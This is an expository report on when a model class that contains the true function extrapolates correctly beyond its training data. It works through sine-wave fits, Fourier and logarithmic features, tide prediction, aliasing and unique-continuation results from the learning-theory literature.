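# Realisability and extrapolation: when a model class that contains the true function predicts correctly outside its training data, and what happens when it does not

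## What does it mean for a model class to contain the true function, and for a prediction to leave the data?

In statistics and machine learning, a learning method takes a finite set of input-output pairs and returns a function that predicts the output at new inputs. Extrapolation is prediction at inputs outside the region that the training inputs came from. Scientists routinely need to extrapolate. For example, *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) fits functions to the free energy of a model magnet above its critical temperature and uses them to predict the free energy below it, where the magnet behaves quite differently.

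Realisability is the assumption that the true function is among the functions the method can return. In the simplest case, this makes extrapolation safe. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023) remark in *Learning to Extrapolate* that a linear function fitted to a linear problem will extrapolate. We need to define some terms before asking whether the same reasoning works for anything more complicated than a straight line.

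### Dots on a sine curve

Suppose someone picks 200 inputs at random between −π and π, measures the sine of each with a small error, and plots the results. The dots trace one full wave, with a dip on the left and a hump on the right. We then want to predict the value at x = 5π/2, or about 7.85. The correct answer is 1, but the nearest input in the data is more than 4.7 units away. Someone who recognises the wave will answer correctly, but someone who has never seen a periodic function could continue the curve in almost any direction. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) also uses the sine curve on this interval as its opening example.

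The sine here is the *true function*, f. Each example is a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is random noise, so the outputs are *noisy observations* of f. The inputs come from a *training distribution*, here the uniform distribution on [−π, π]. Its *support* is, loosely, the region from which training examples can come. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) formally define the support as the set of points for which every open set containing the point has positive probability. When the support is an interval or a box, we can call it the *training window*.

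The support is a property of the distribution, not of the particular sample. More data would fill the small gaps between the 200 dots because those gaps are inside the support, but no amount of data from this distribution would put a dot at 7.85, which is outside the support.

With several input variables, a point can be outside the support without being extreme in any one of them. A method trained only on cold dry days and hot humid days has to extrapolate on the first hot dry day, even though its training data include that temperature and that humidity. Netanyahu and colleagues treat such new combinations as a special case of extrapolation, which can be easier than other cases if the true function has the right structure.

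### Picking a function from a class

The *model class* is the set of functions from which a learning method picks its answer. All straight lines a + bx make up one class; all the functions that a neural network of a given size can compute, as its weights vary, make up another. The usual way to pick is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing the function with the smallest average error on the training sample. With squared error, and writing M for the class and n for the number of examples, this is the form that Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, give for standard regression:

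f̂ = the g in M that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

We fit a model to a training sample to get low error on new inputs. The average error over those inputs is called the *in-distribution error* if they come from the training distribution, and the *out-of-distribution (OOD) error* if they come from another distribution.

A class is *realisable* for f, or *well specified*, if some function in it equals f at every possible input. For example, the waves A sin(x + c), with any height A and offset c, form a realisable class for the sine. A class is *misspecified* if it contains no function that equals f everywhere, as when f is the sine and the class contains only straight lines.

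Learning theory often uses a weaker definition of realisability, which requires only that some function in the class has zero error under the training distribution. That function may differ from the true function outside the distribution's support. This definition is enough for the theorems that use it, but not for this report. Aguilar and colleagues require the function to equal the true function at every input, "not merely on W", where W is their training window. From here on, "realisability" has this stronger meaning.

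*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) reviews the two standard settings for learning guarantees. The original setting, due to Valiant and to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, assumes realisability. Given enough examples, the error on new inputs is then very probably below any chosen small number ε. Haussler, and then Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, introduced the *agnostic* setting, which drops this assumption. In that setting, the error will very probably be within ε of the smallest error that any function in the class achieves, so the guarantee allows a large error when even the best function in the class has one.

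In the agnostic setting, ERM approaches the *best in-class approximant*, the member of the class with the smallest expected error under the training distribution. For straight lines fitted to the sine on [−π, π], this is the line through the origin with slope 3/π², about 0.30. Its mean squared error on the interval is moderate, about 0.20. At 7.85, outside the interval, it predicts 2.39, while the true value is 1.

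Which function is best depends on the region where error is measured. On the interval [π, 3π], the best straight line has the same slope but crosses zero at 2π, and it predicts 0.48 at the query point. A misspecified class can therefore have different best functions for the training and test regions, and the training data lead to the first. For this reason, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, judge a misspecified model against the best fit under the test distribution. In a well-specified class, the true function is best in both regions, which is the main reason to hope that realisability helps.

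### Why the usual guarantee ends at the edge of the support

Both guarantees above apply only to new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. The proof for the simplest case shows why. In that case, the setting is realisable, the class is finite, and the outputs are yes-or-no without noise. A function counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs from the training distribution. A bad function therefore has a chance greater than ε of being wrong on each random training example, so the chance that it fits all n examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Adding these chances over the class shows that ln(|M|/δ)/ε examples are enough to rule out every bad function with probability at least 1 − δ, where |M| is the number of functions in the class. For a million functions, 1% error and 99% confidence, that is about 1,850 examples.

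The argument works because the training examples are drawn from the same distribution that defines "bad". A function that is wrong only outside that distribution's support makes no errors on the training examples, so the probability of detecting its errors is zero for any n.

The regression picture shows the same thing. Take the functions

g(x) = sin x + c · max(0, x − π)

for different constants c. Each equals the sine up to π and then bends away at a slope set by c. All of them have exactly the same training error, since the sum that ERM minimises has no term for any input beyond π. At the query point, c = 0 gives the correct answer of 1, c = 1 gives 5.7, and c = −10 gives about −46.

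All of this applies beyond ERM. Chen and Xia state as a fact about probability that the training distribution determines the relation between input and output only on its own support, and that outside it the relation is mathematically arbitrary. A method's predictions there come from its assumptions. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) attributes the poor extrapolation of flexible models, including neural networks, to how few assumptions they make about the process behind the data, which also makes them good at interpolation.

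In learning theory, to "generalise" usually means to do well on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators* (Rowan, 2026), an engineer's account of data-driven models, uses the word to mean accurate prediction beyond the scenarios used for calibration, which is a much stronger requirement.

### Shifts that stay inside the support

A change of distribution does not always require extrapolation. In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and output stays the same. If the new inputs fall inside the training support, the training data can remain informative about all of them.

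Suppose the dots come from [−π, π] as before, but the queries come only from [π/2, π]. That interval is a quarter of the window, so the test distribution is four times as dense there as the training distribution. Squared errors there count four times as much, so the OOD error is at most four times the in-distribution error. In general, if the test density is at most κ times the training density everywhere, the OOD error is at most κ times the in-distribution error. So if the in-distribution error goes to zero, the OOD error does too, even without assuming realisability.

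If the queries move to [π, 3π], no finite κ exists, because the training density there is zero. Netanyahu and colleagues use "extrapolation" only for cases like this, where the test distribution puts positive probability on a region where the training distribution puts none. The distinction is easy to miss in the literature, since "out-of-distribution" covers both this case and the one where κ is finite, and some standard methods for adapting to a new distribution assume that the test support lies within the training support.

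Other bounds do not need overlapping supports. They typically add a penalty to the in-distribution error for the distance between the two distributions, which is roughly how far the training inputs would have to move to become the test inputs. Adcock and colleagues point out that such bounds are meaningful only for small shifts. In the sine example, every input has to move by 2π, and the penalty for that stays the same however many data points one collects. These bounds therefore do not guarantee that the OOD error goes to zero when the in-distribution error does.

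The definition of covariate shift is harder to apply outside the support of the training data. It assumes that the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same, which new measurements can test at inputs where old ones exist. Outside the support there are no old measurements to compare with, so the assumption needs some other justification, such as a physical law.

### Features, and models that can fit anything

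Three more terms concern how people build model classes. A *feature map* φ is a fixed transformation applied to the input before fitting, so that the method fits a function of φ(x) instead of x. For example, with φ(x) = (1, x, x²), a method that can fit only linear functions can fit any parabola.

*Fourier features* are sines and cosines of the input at chosen frequencies. For example, the linear combinations of the features φ(x) = (sin x, cos x) are exactly the waves A sin(x + c). The *random* Fourier features method draws the frequencies at random, then fits only the weights. The idea comes from Rahimi and Recht, and *Random Fourier Features in Near-Linear Time* (2026) reviews it.

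A *universal approximator* is a family of models that can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Neural networks of unlimited size are the usual example. The restriction to a bounded region is essential. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) notes that networks cannot stay uniformly close to sin x along the whole real line unless they use an activation function (the simple nonlinear function inside each unit) designed for the purpose.

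Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that the well-specified setting, or realisability, holds at least approximately in many applications. This is plausible on a bounded region, because a large enough network can closely approximate the sine on all of [−π, 3π], including the query point. But Wei and colleagues observe that an unrestricted class also contains functions that fit the training data exactly and take arbitrarily large values elsewhere. They conclude that extrapolation with such a class is ill-posed.

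### The claim about the region without data

Realisability in the strong sense requires two things. First, some function in the class must match f on the training support. Data bear on this directly, since a poor fit to plenty of data is evidence against it. Second, *the same* function must match f everywhere else. In the sine example, the first requirement is that the class contains a function with the right shape between −π and π. The second requires the true curve to keep oscillating at 7.85 and at 7,850, where nobody has measured it. Anyone who assumes realisability has therefore already assumed something about the answer to the extrapolation problem.

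Even if both parts of the assumption hold, and the model fits noiseless data with zero error over the whole training support, its predictions may still be wrong elsewhere. Fitting a straight line recovers the true function exactly, but fitting the class of bent sines above may not, even though that class contains the true function at c = 0. The difference is that straight lines have *unique continuation*, also called identifiability, which means that any two functions in the class that agree on the training support agree everywhere.

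## When does a correct class recover the true function everywhere?

Many curves can be recovered exactly, as straight lines can, once a suitable transformation makes them linear. Aguilar and colleagues state the general result as a lemma with two conditions.

### The lemma and its proof

The lemma involves two transformations. One is the feature map φ, which acts on the input. The other is a *label map* ψ, which acts on the output. It must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so that it has an inverse ψ⁻¹. The logarithm is a common choice. ERM looks for a function g in the class M that makes g(φ(x)) match ψ(y) on the training examples. If it returns ĝ, the prediction on the original scale is

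f̂(x) = ψ⁻¹(ĝ(φ(x)))

If the outputs need no transformation, then ψ(y) = y and ψ drops out of the formula. The conditions are:

1. Realisability: some g* in M satisfies g*(φ(x)) = ψ(f(x)) for every possible input x.
2. Identifiability: given noiseless examples from the training window, ERM returns g* with probability 1.

If both hold, f̂ has zero error on every test distribution.

Applying ψ⁻¹ to both sides of the first condition gives f(x) = ψ⁻¹(g*(φ(x))) for every x. By the second condition, ĝ = g*, so f̂(x) = f(x) for every x, and the average error is zero for any distribution of test inputs.

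This conclusion is much stronger than the usual guarantees of learning theory. "Every test distribution" includes those that always produce the same input, so the prediction has to be right at every input. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) calls this "exact learning" and points out that it is the same as doing well on the worst possible test distribution.

Aguilar and colleagues describe the mathematics as textbook material and claim only the common framing of several familiar examples as their contribution. Other researchers had used the principle before, including Xu, Bastani and Bastani, whose *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification* (2021) starts from the argument that a model generalises to arbitrary shifts if one can identify its true parameters.

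### How much the second condition assumes

Aguilar and colleagues call realisability the "load-bearing" assumption and identifiability a generic regularity condition. This is fair for the linear examples they prove, where identifiability only requires a small matrix to be invertible. For other classes, it understates the importance of identifiability, because assuming that ERM returns the right function assumes most of what we wanted to know.

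A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but it also contains more functions that ERM could return instead, so enlarging the class to meet the first condition makes the second harder to meet. The class of all functions always satisfies the first condition and, for any bounded window, always fails the second.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same two requirements in *Exactness at Inference*, calling them *representability* and *observability*. Their examples use ReLU networks, which compute functions made of straight pieces. Such a network can represent |x| exactly, and after training on an interval around the corner at zero, it extrapolates with essentially no error. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three teeth does not enable it to predict the other forty-seven. Even the success with |x| depends partly on the training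 procedure, because the data do not rule out a network with another corner outside the interval.

Xu and colleagues prove that the second condition can hold for quadratic neural networks, which compute f(x) = xᵀθθᵀx for a matrix of weights θ. No amount of data can identify θ itself, because θ and −θ give the same function. But θθᵀ determines the function completely, and they prove that data can identify the function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, can find it. This is enough for extrapolation because the proof of the lemma depends on correct predictions, not on a particular set of weights.

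### Two samples of a sine wave

The standard example uses f(x) = sin x, the Fourier features φ(x) = (sin x, cos x), and no label map. M is the class of linear functions of the two features, so every candidate has the form a sin x + b cos x. The fitting method is *ordinary least squares*, which is ERM with squared error over a linear class.

Realisability is immediate, because a = 1 and b = 0 give sin x at every real number. To check identifiability, suppose we have noiseless samples at x = 0.5 and x = 1.2. The features at these inputs are (0.4794, 0.8776) and (0.9320, 0.3624), and the outputs are 0.4794 and 0.9320. A perfect fit therefore has to solve

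0.4794a + 0.8776b = 0.4794

0.9320a + 0.3624b = 0.9320

Multiplying the first equation by 0.3624 and the second by 0.8776, then subtracting the second from the first, cancels the b terms and leaves −0.6442a = −0.6442, so a = 1. Substituting this into the first equation gives b = 0. The features at x = 20 are (0.9129, 0.4081), so the prediction is 1 × 0.9129 + 0 × 0.4081 = 0.9129, which is sin 20. The nearest sample is 18.8 units away, or about three periods of the wave.

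It may look as if we put the answer in by hand, since the sine is one of the features. We did supply the period. The data supply the height and the offset, which the two weights encode as follows:

A sin(x + c) = (A cos c) sin x + (A sin c) cos x

If the true function were 2 sin(x + π/3), samples at the same two inputs would give a = 1 and b ≈ 1.732. The height is then √(a² + b²) = 2, and the ratio of the weights gives the offset.

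Some pairs of inputs do not work. The number −0.6442 in the calculation is sin(0.5 − 1.2). For samples at x₁ and x₂ it becomes

sin x₁ cos x₂ − cos x₁ sin x₂ = sin(x₁ − x₂)

and the equations have a single solution unless this is zero, which happens only when the inputs differ by a multiple of π. For example, every wave in the class takes opposite values at 0.5 and 0.5 + π, so the second sample repeats what the first one told us. The functions sin x + t sin(x − 0.5) then fit both samples perfectly for any t. With t = 10, the prediction at x = 20 is 6.97.

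If the inputs come at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of hitting an exact multiple of π is zero, so Aguilar and colleagues conclude that least squares on two or more noiseless samples recovers the true weights with probability 1. This holds however narrow the window is. In principle, two samples a thousandth of a unit apart determine the wave everywhere, although even slight noise would ruin a prediction made from them.

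### Several known frequencies

The same method extends to a sum of K waves with known frequencies ω₁, …, ω_K:

f(x) = Σₖ Aₖ sin(ωₖx + cₖ) = Σₖ (aₖ sin ωₖx + bₖ cos ωₖx)

Each of the K frequencies contributes two features, each with an unknown weight, so there are 2K unknowns. If the frequencies are positive and all different, 2K noiseless samples at random inputs determine the weights with probability 1. The determinant of the equations is an analytic function of the sample positions, and the different frequencies ensure that it is not zero everywhere. It is therefore zero only on a set of positions that has probability zero.

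Tide tables are a practical use of this class. The motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun fix the frequencies in advance. For example, the Moon's main tide peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes. The height and timing of each wave vary from coast to coast, so they have to be measured locally. NOAA, the US ocean agency, adds up 37 of these waves to make its predictions, according to its explainer *What are Harmonic Constituents?* That gives 75 unknowns, two weights for each wave and the average water level. If the readings were exact, 75 hourly ones would be enough, which would take just over three days. In practice, NOAA uses at least 30 days of data, and needs a year to observe all 37 waves directly.

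Foreman, Cherniawsky and Ballantyne (2009) give a direct check of the noiseless result in *Versatile Harmonic Tidal Analysis*. They generated two months of artificial hourly sea levels for Tofino, British Columbia, from eight waves. Two pairs of waves were so close in frequency that separating the waves in each pair would normally take about six months of data. The fit also included dozens of frequencies that were not in the signal. Without noise, it still recovered all four closely spaced waves to the precision of the computer. With noise at 25% of the tidal signal, the estimated heights of two of them were about 20% off.

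Realisability holds only for the astronomical part of real tides. Wind and air pressure also move the water, and *Tide Prediction*, from the Virginia Institute of Marine Science, attributes to them most of the gap between predicted and observed tides. On 1 January 2003, a storm raised the water at the mouth of Chesapeake Bay well above the prediction, although the tide kept to its predicted timing.

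The argument above applies only when the frequencies are known. If the method has to find them as well, the problem is no longer linear. Aguilar and colleagues tested this case with a neural network whose input frequencies were adjustable, starting from random values between 0.1 and 10. The true function was a plain sine and the network had 4,096 training examples. Training often failed to find the correct frequency, even though the network could represent it. Outside the window, the root-mean-square error averaged 0.74 over 100 runs, compared with 0.004 for the same kind of network with the frequency fixed at the correct value. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of about 0.71.

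### Power laws and exponentials

Logarithms turn two more families of curves into straight lines. For a power law f(x) = αx^β, with α and x positive, taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log f(x) = log α + β log x

This is linear in the features (1, log x), with ψ = log as the label map. Scientists know the method as a log-log fit. For an exponential f(x) = αe^(βx), the same step gives

log f(x) = log α + βx

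which is linear in (1, x). This is a log-y fit. In both cases, two noiseless samples at different inputs determine α and β.

Suppose the true function is 3x², and we sample it at 1.2 and 1.8, where it equals 4.32 and 9.72. The log-log fit gives β = ln(9.72/4.32) / ln(1.8/1.2) = 0.811/0.405 = 2, and then α = 4.32/1.2² = 3. At x = 10 the fitted function predicts 300, which is correct.

An exponential with β ≈ 1.35 also passes through the same two samples, and it predicts about 632,000 at x = 10. Two samples are enough to determine a single function in either class, but only the first class contains the true function. A third exact sample would expose the error here. At x = 1.5, for example, the true value is 6.75 and the exponential gives 6.48.

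The log-log fit also works on real data when a power law holds. Kepler's third law makes a planet's orbital period proportional to its distance from the star to the power 1.5, times the star's mass to the power −0.5. Aguilar and colleagues fitted these exponents to 1,881 planets within 0.5 astronomical units of their stars (half the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and obtained 1.493 and −0.493. The average error was 3.8% on 481 planets farther out, compared with 4.2% on the closer planets.

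### Why a Fourier map helps more than a logarithm

The Fourier and logarithmic examples both satisfy the lemma, but their geometry differs. In the Fourier example, the map x ↦ (sin x, cos x) wraps the number line around the unit circle, so inputs that differ by a multiple of 2π map to the same point. The query x = 20 maps to the same point as 20 − 6π ≈ 1.15, which is between the samples at 0.5 and 1.2. Predicting at x = 20 is therefore interpolation on the circle, even though 20 is far outside the data on the number line.

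A second argument for extrapolation does not need a linear class. Any function of (sin x, cos x) repeats every 2π, and so does the true sine, so the error at x is the same as the error at x − 2π. If the training inputs are uniform on [−π, π] and the test inputs are uniform on [π, 3π], both sets give the same distribution of (sin x, cos x). The out-of-distribution error then equals the in-distribution error exactly, whether the fit is good or bad.

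Experiments with several periodic inputs also show nearly equal accuracy on shifted and unshifted inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on the sines and cosines of four inputs to predict a product of four sine waves, then tested them on both unshifted inputs and inputs shifted by a full period. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average. With 81 training examples, the mean R² was −0.79 on unshifted inputs and −0.78 on shifted ones. With 625 examples, it was 0.988 on both. The sine and cosine features prevented the shift from reducing accuracy, but the network still needed enough data to learn the function.

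The folding argument requires training data all around the circle, but the linear class does not. The input x = 23 folds to about 4.15, on the opposite side of the circle from both of our samples, yet the two-sample fit predicts sin 23 = −0.846 correctly because a = 1 and b = 0 hold everywhere. A flexible network trained only between 0.5 and 1.2 would have no data near 4.15, so it would still have to extrapolate.

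A linear class may exclude the true function even when the features are enough to express it nonlinearly. Aguilar and colleagues fitted sin x cos 2x using the sines and cosines of x and 2x as features. This function equals ½(sin 3x − sin x), and no linear combination of the features produces sin 3x. Least squares had an error of about 82% outside the training window. A neural network can build sin 3x nonlinearly from the features, for example as 3 sin x − 4 sin³x, and its error was 2.5%. Realisability therefore depends on the feature map and the class together.

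Taking logarithms compresses the inputs but preserves their order, so test inputs outside the training range stay outside it. If the training window is [1, 2] and the test region is [2, 10], log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and from 0.69 to 2.30 in testing. The model therefore has to continue in a straight line beyond the training data. Least squares does this automatically, and a neural network generally does not. On noisy samples of x² from this window, Aguilar and colleagues report a test error of 3.2% for the log-log least-squares fit and 83.3% for a network given the same transformed data. On the planetary data, a network given the logarithms of distance and mass had an error of 60.9% on the outer orbits, against 3.8% for least squares.

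### The sine experiment

Aguilar and colleagues compared these methods on the sine. They trained on 128 noiseless points from [−π, π] and tested on 128 points from [π, 3π]. The neural network had five hidden layers of 256 units each and was trained for 3,000 passes through the data. They reported the average absolute error as a percentage of the average absolute value of the true function, so a model that always predicts zero scores 100%.

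| Method | Input to the method | Error on [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (sin x, cos x) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural network | (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |

Least squares behaves as the lemma predicts. The lemma does not cover the network with Fourier features, because that network only approximates the sine, as its 0.3% error inside the window shows. The folding argument applies to the network and explains why its errors in the two regions are equal.

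The network with raw inputs fits the training window just as well, but outside that window it does worse than predicting zero. Its average error there is about 0.99, for a wave whose height is 1. The two networks have the same hidden layers and training examples, and differ only in how they transform the input. Their errors on [−π, π] don't indicate which of them will extrapolate.

The perfect score for least squares also depends on the true function remaining a sine beyond π. Aguilar and colleagues scored the same predictions against the sine's degree-nine Taylor polynomial, which stays within about 1% of the sine on the training window. If that polynomial were the true function, the least-squares error on [π, 3π] would be 99.8%.

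## Why can a class contain the truth and still leave its continuation undecided?

ERM can fail to find the true function for two reasons, even when the class contains it and the data have no noise. First, the training procedure may get stuck, as it often did when the network had to learn the frequency of the sine. Second, the class may contain another function that matches the true one on the entire training support but differs from it elsewhere. Better optimisation can fix the first problem, but neither it nor more data from the same support can fix the second.

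### A condition on the class

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) rules out such a rival by assuming unique continuation (Assumption 2), which means that functions in the class that agree on the training support agree everywhere. Whether this condition holds depends only on the class and the support, not on the fitting method or the sample size.

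Many classes are easier to check because adding two members, or multiplying one by a number, always gives another member. The difference between any two members is then also a member, so it is enough to check that the only member equal to zero throughout the support is the function that is zero everywhere. The bent sines from the beginning of the report agree on the whole training window but separate beyond it, because any two of them differ by a multiple of max(0, x − π), which is zero on the window and grows without limit after it.

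Christiansen and colleagues study a harder problem than ordinary regression, because they allow hidden variables that affect both the input and the output. If doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, for example, a curve fitted to dose and recovery mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of the illness, so it gets the drug's effect wrong even at doses that appear in the data. They therefore need two more assumptions. The first is that the training distribution determines the true function on the support. The second is that the interventions that produce the test distributions are "well-behaved", meaning that either at least one of them cuts the link between the hidden variables and the input, or all of them leave the hidden variables' influence on the input in its original form.

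Christiansen and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.4 that, under these assumptions and unique continuation, the training distribution determines a predictor whose worst-case error over the test distributions is arbitrarily close to the best possible. Without hidden variables, the training distribution already determines any continuous true function on its support, so unique continuation is the only assumption still in question. The result holds however far the test distribution is from the training distribution, which is a large improvement on bounds that add a penalty for that distance.

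### Why continuity and smoothness are not enough

If the class is the set of all continuous functions, no predictor is guaranteed to extrapolate well. Proposition 4.7 in the same paper shows this for interventions that extend the support to a region with some width. For any predictor and any number c, there is a possible true function, compatible with the training distribution, for which the predictor's worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by at least c.

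Whatever value p a method predicts at 7.85, one of the bent sines passes through p + 100 there, and another through p plus a million. If either is the true function, the method still predicts p and is wrong by that amount. A continuous function can also stay far from the predictions over a whole interval around 7.85, which makes the average error there large too.

Sharp corners have nothing to do with it. Consider the function

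s(x) = exp(−1/(x − π)) for x > π, and s(x) = 0 otherwise

The function s has derivatives of every order at every point, and all of them are zero at π. So sin x + c · s(x) is infinitely smooth and matches the sine on the whole window for every c. At 7.85, s is about 0.81, so c = 10 gives a value of 9.1 instead of 1. Analytic functions, which have a convergent power series around every point, have a unique continuation from an interval, but it is very sensitive to small errors in the data.

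Unique continuation isn't necessary in every problem. For example, two functions might differ only where no test input falls. Christiansen and colleagues describe it as necessary when the class is flexible enough, and give the continuous functions as an example.

### Limiting the slope

A class can also limit the true function's continuation to a range without determining it uniquely. Suppose every function in the class has a slope of at most K in absolute value. Two such functions that agree at the edge of the support differ by at most 2Kδ at distance δ from it, because they separate fastest when one rises at rate K and the other falls at rate K. Their squared difference is therefore at most 4δ²K².

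Proposition 4.5 of Christiansen and colleagues gives this bound, where δ is the distance from the support to the farthest test input. It limits how far the mean squared error can exceed the optimum when every intervention removes the hidden variables' influence on the input. If only some interventions do, the bound has a further term proportional to δK.

For the sine, K = 1. At a distance of δ = 0.1 from the support, the bound is 0.04, which is small for a wave of height 1. At the point 7.85, where δ is about 4.71, the bound is 89, whereas predicting zero everywhere never gives a squared error above 1. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that this kind of guarantee is reasonable only close to the support.

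Someone still has to supply K. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, take it from the data by assuming that the true function's derivatives are no more extreme outside the support than inside it. They can choose which order of derivative to restrict. A Taylor expansion from each point of the support then gives an upper and a lower limit at the query point, and they keep the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit.

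On [−π, π] the slope of the sine covers its full range from −1 to 1. Just outside the window, at π + 0.1, the first-derivative version places the function between −0.1 and 0.1. The second-derivative version places it between −0.105 and −0.095, and the true value is −0.0998. At 7.85 the second-derivative version gives the wider range, from −15.8 to 6.4, compared with −4.7 to 4.7 for the first. Restricting the second derivative instead of the first narrows the range near the edge but widens it far away, because the uncertainty at a distance δ past the edge grows as δ² instead of δ.

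The two limits meet when the restricted derivative is constant over the support. If the data lie on a straight line, the slope has only one value, so under the assumption the line must continue. But the assumption can be false. It fails for eˣ, because every derivative of eˣ is larger beyond the right edge of any window than anywhere inside it. The true curve then leaves the range between the two limits.

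### A wave of unknown frequency

So far the rivals have come from very large classes. A class with three unknown numbers can have the same problem. Take all waves A sin(ωx + c), where the height A, the frequency ω and the offset c are all unknown, and suppose that we can measure only at multiples of 0.5. Two of the waves in this class are

sin x and sin((1 + 4π)x)

At a grid point x = k/2, with k a whole number, the second wave equals sin(k/2 + 2πk). Adding 2πk does not change a sine, so this equals sin(k/2), the value of the first wave. Halfway between the first two grid points, at x = 0.25, the waves differ, with values sin(0.25) = 0.247 and sin(0.25 + π) = −0.247. Waves with frequencies 1 + 8π, 1 + 12π and so on also match at the grid points, an effect engineers call *aliasing*.

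The training support here is the grid, so the point 0.25 lies outside it even though there are data on both sides. Collecting more readings on the same grid does not help distinguish the two waves. Testing the fitted wave far from the data would not help either if the test inputs continued the same grid. For example, both waves equal 0.913 at x = 20, but at x = 20.25 one is 0.986 and the other is −0.986.

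If we know that the frequency is 1, the rival wave is no longer in the class, and the same data determine the true wave. Two neighbouring grid points are enough to determine its height and offset, as in the earlier two-sample example.

On a grid with spacing 0.5, the weaker assumption that all frequencies lie strictly between 0 and 2π is also enough. Two different waves in this smaller class cannot agree at four consecutive grid points, so four exact readings at such points identify the wave. The assumption excludes the rival, whose frequency is about 13.6.

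The other remedy is to change the support. If the inputs come from a whole interval, however short, unique continuation holds even when the frequency is unknown and unlimited. Every wave satisfies f″ = −ω²f, so the curve on the interval determines ω, and then the height and offset. But this requires the entire curve there, and a real sample is finite. By Dirichlet's approximation theorem, for any finite set of inputs there are very high frequencies whose waves pass as close as we like to every reading. With even slight noise, a method with no upper limit on frequency can therefore fit the sample with a wave that oscillates rapidly between the readings.

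### Fixed features and fixed continuations

The known-frequency waves are weighted sums of fixed features, and unique continuation is easy to check for any class of this type. Call the features ν₁(x), …, νₖ(x), so that the class contains every sum γ₁ν₁(x) + … + γₖνₖ(x). Christiansen and colleagues require E[ν(X)ν(X)ᵀ], the matrix of average products of the features under the training distribution, to be positive definite. If a weighted sum is zero on the support, its average square, γᵀE[ν(X)ν(X)ᵀ]γ, is also zero. Because the matrix is positive definite, every weight must then be zero, so the only member of the class that vanishes on the support is the zero function.

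The features have to be linearly independent on the support of the training inputs, not just on the whole line. Suppose the features are x and |x|, and the training inputs lie between 1 and 2. The functions 3x and 3|x| are both in the class and agree at every training input, but at x = −1 the first equals −3 and the second equals 3. Adding a region of negative inputs to the training data would distinguish them.

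A class can also allow almost any smooth curve inside the support and still leave no freedom outside it. Christiansen and colleagues consider differentiable functions that continue as a straight line from the nearest point of the support, with the value and slope they have there. The curve inside the support therefore determines the function outside it, so unique continuation holds. Their method NILE uses this class by fitting a flexible curve on an interval and extending it linearly in both directions.

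Fitted to the sine on [−π, π], this rule continues with slope −1 and predicts −4.7 at 7.85, where the true value is 1. If the training window had ended at π/2, where the slope is zero, the rule would have happened to predict the correct value. The rule assumes that the function becomes linear where the data stop, and a natural process usually has no reason to straighten out there. Christiansen and colleagues present linear continuation as a reasonable default for people without specific background knowledge, and they note that their proofs work with any other rule under which the function's values on the support determine it everywhere.

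That last remark also shows that unique continuation is easy to achieve by itself. The rule "continue at the last value forever" achieves it, and Pfister and Bühlmann list tree ensembles, a popular family of prediction methods, among those that implicitly assume this rule. The rule "continue at the last value, then jump to 1,000 after ten units" also leaves only one continuation. It is much harder to find a rule that the true function satisfies, which is the realisability half of the problem.

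### Sums of one-variable functions

With several inputs, a class can fix the predictions for new combinations without fixing the shape of any single curve. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study functions of the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

where each fᵢ is arbitrary and may also depend on a small group of inputs instead of one. They assume that each input, taken alone, has a similar distribution in training and testing, while the combinations may be very different. They prove that such models extrapolate if the covariance of the features is well conditioned, which roughly means that the features do not move too closely together in training.

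Suppose a city's electricity demand is a temperature effect plus a humidity effect, and that it is 30 units on cold dry days and 50 on hot humid days. These data don't determine the demand on hot dry days. Heat might add all 20 extra units, or none, or it might add 35 while humidity subtracts 15. Every such split fits the data perfectly because heat and humidity always occur together in them, which also means their covariance matrix has no inverse.

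If the data also include cold humid days with a demand of 32, then humidity accounts for 2 units, so heat accounts for 18, and demand on hot dry days must be 30 + 18 = 48. Nobody has observed such a day, but any function in the class that fits the three observed combinations gives this value.

For continuous inputs, the condition has to exclude curved relationships between inputs as well as straight ones. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly over [−1, 1] and x₂ equals x₁². The two inputs are uncorrelated, but x₁² − x₂ is zero at every training input, so we can add any multiple of it to a fitted function without changing the fit.

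The result holds only if each input stays within its observed range, so it doesn't cover a day hotter than any in the data. The inputs' effects must also be additive. If dry heat is easier to bear than humid heat, the true demand on a hot dry day might be 40, and no data from the other three kinds of day would reveal it.

*Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a sum of two functions, one from a smaller class than the other. The test error is less sensitive to changes in how the two inputs combine than to changes in the distribution of the more complicated function's input. The main analysis assumes that the test density is at most a fixed multiple of the training density, so it concerns shifts within the training support.

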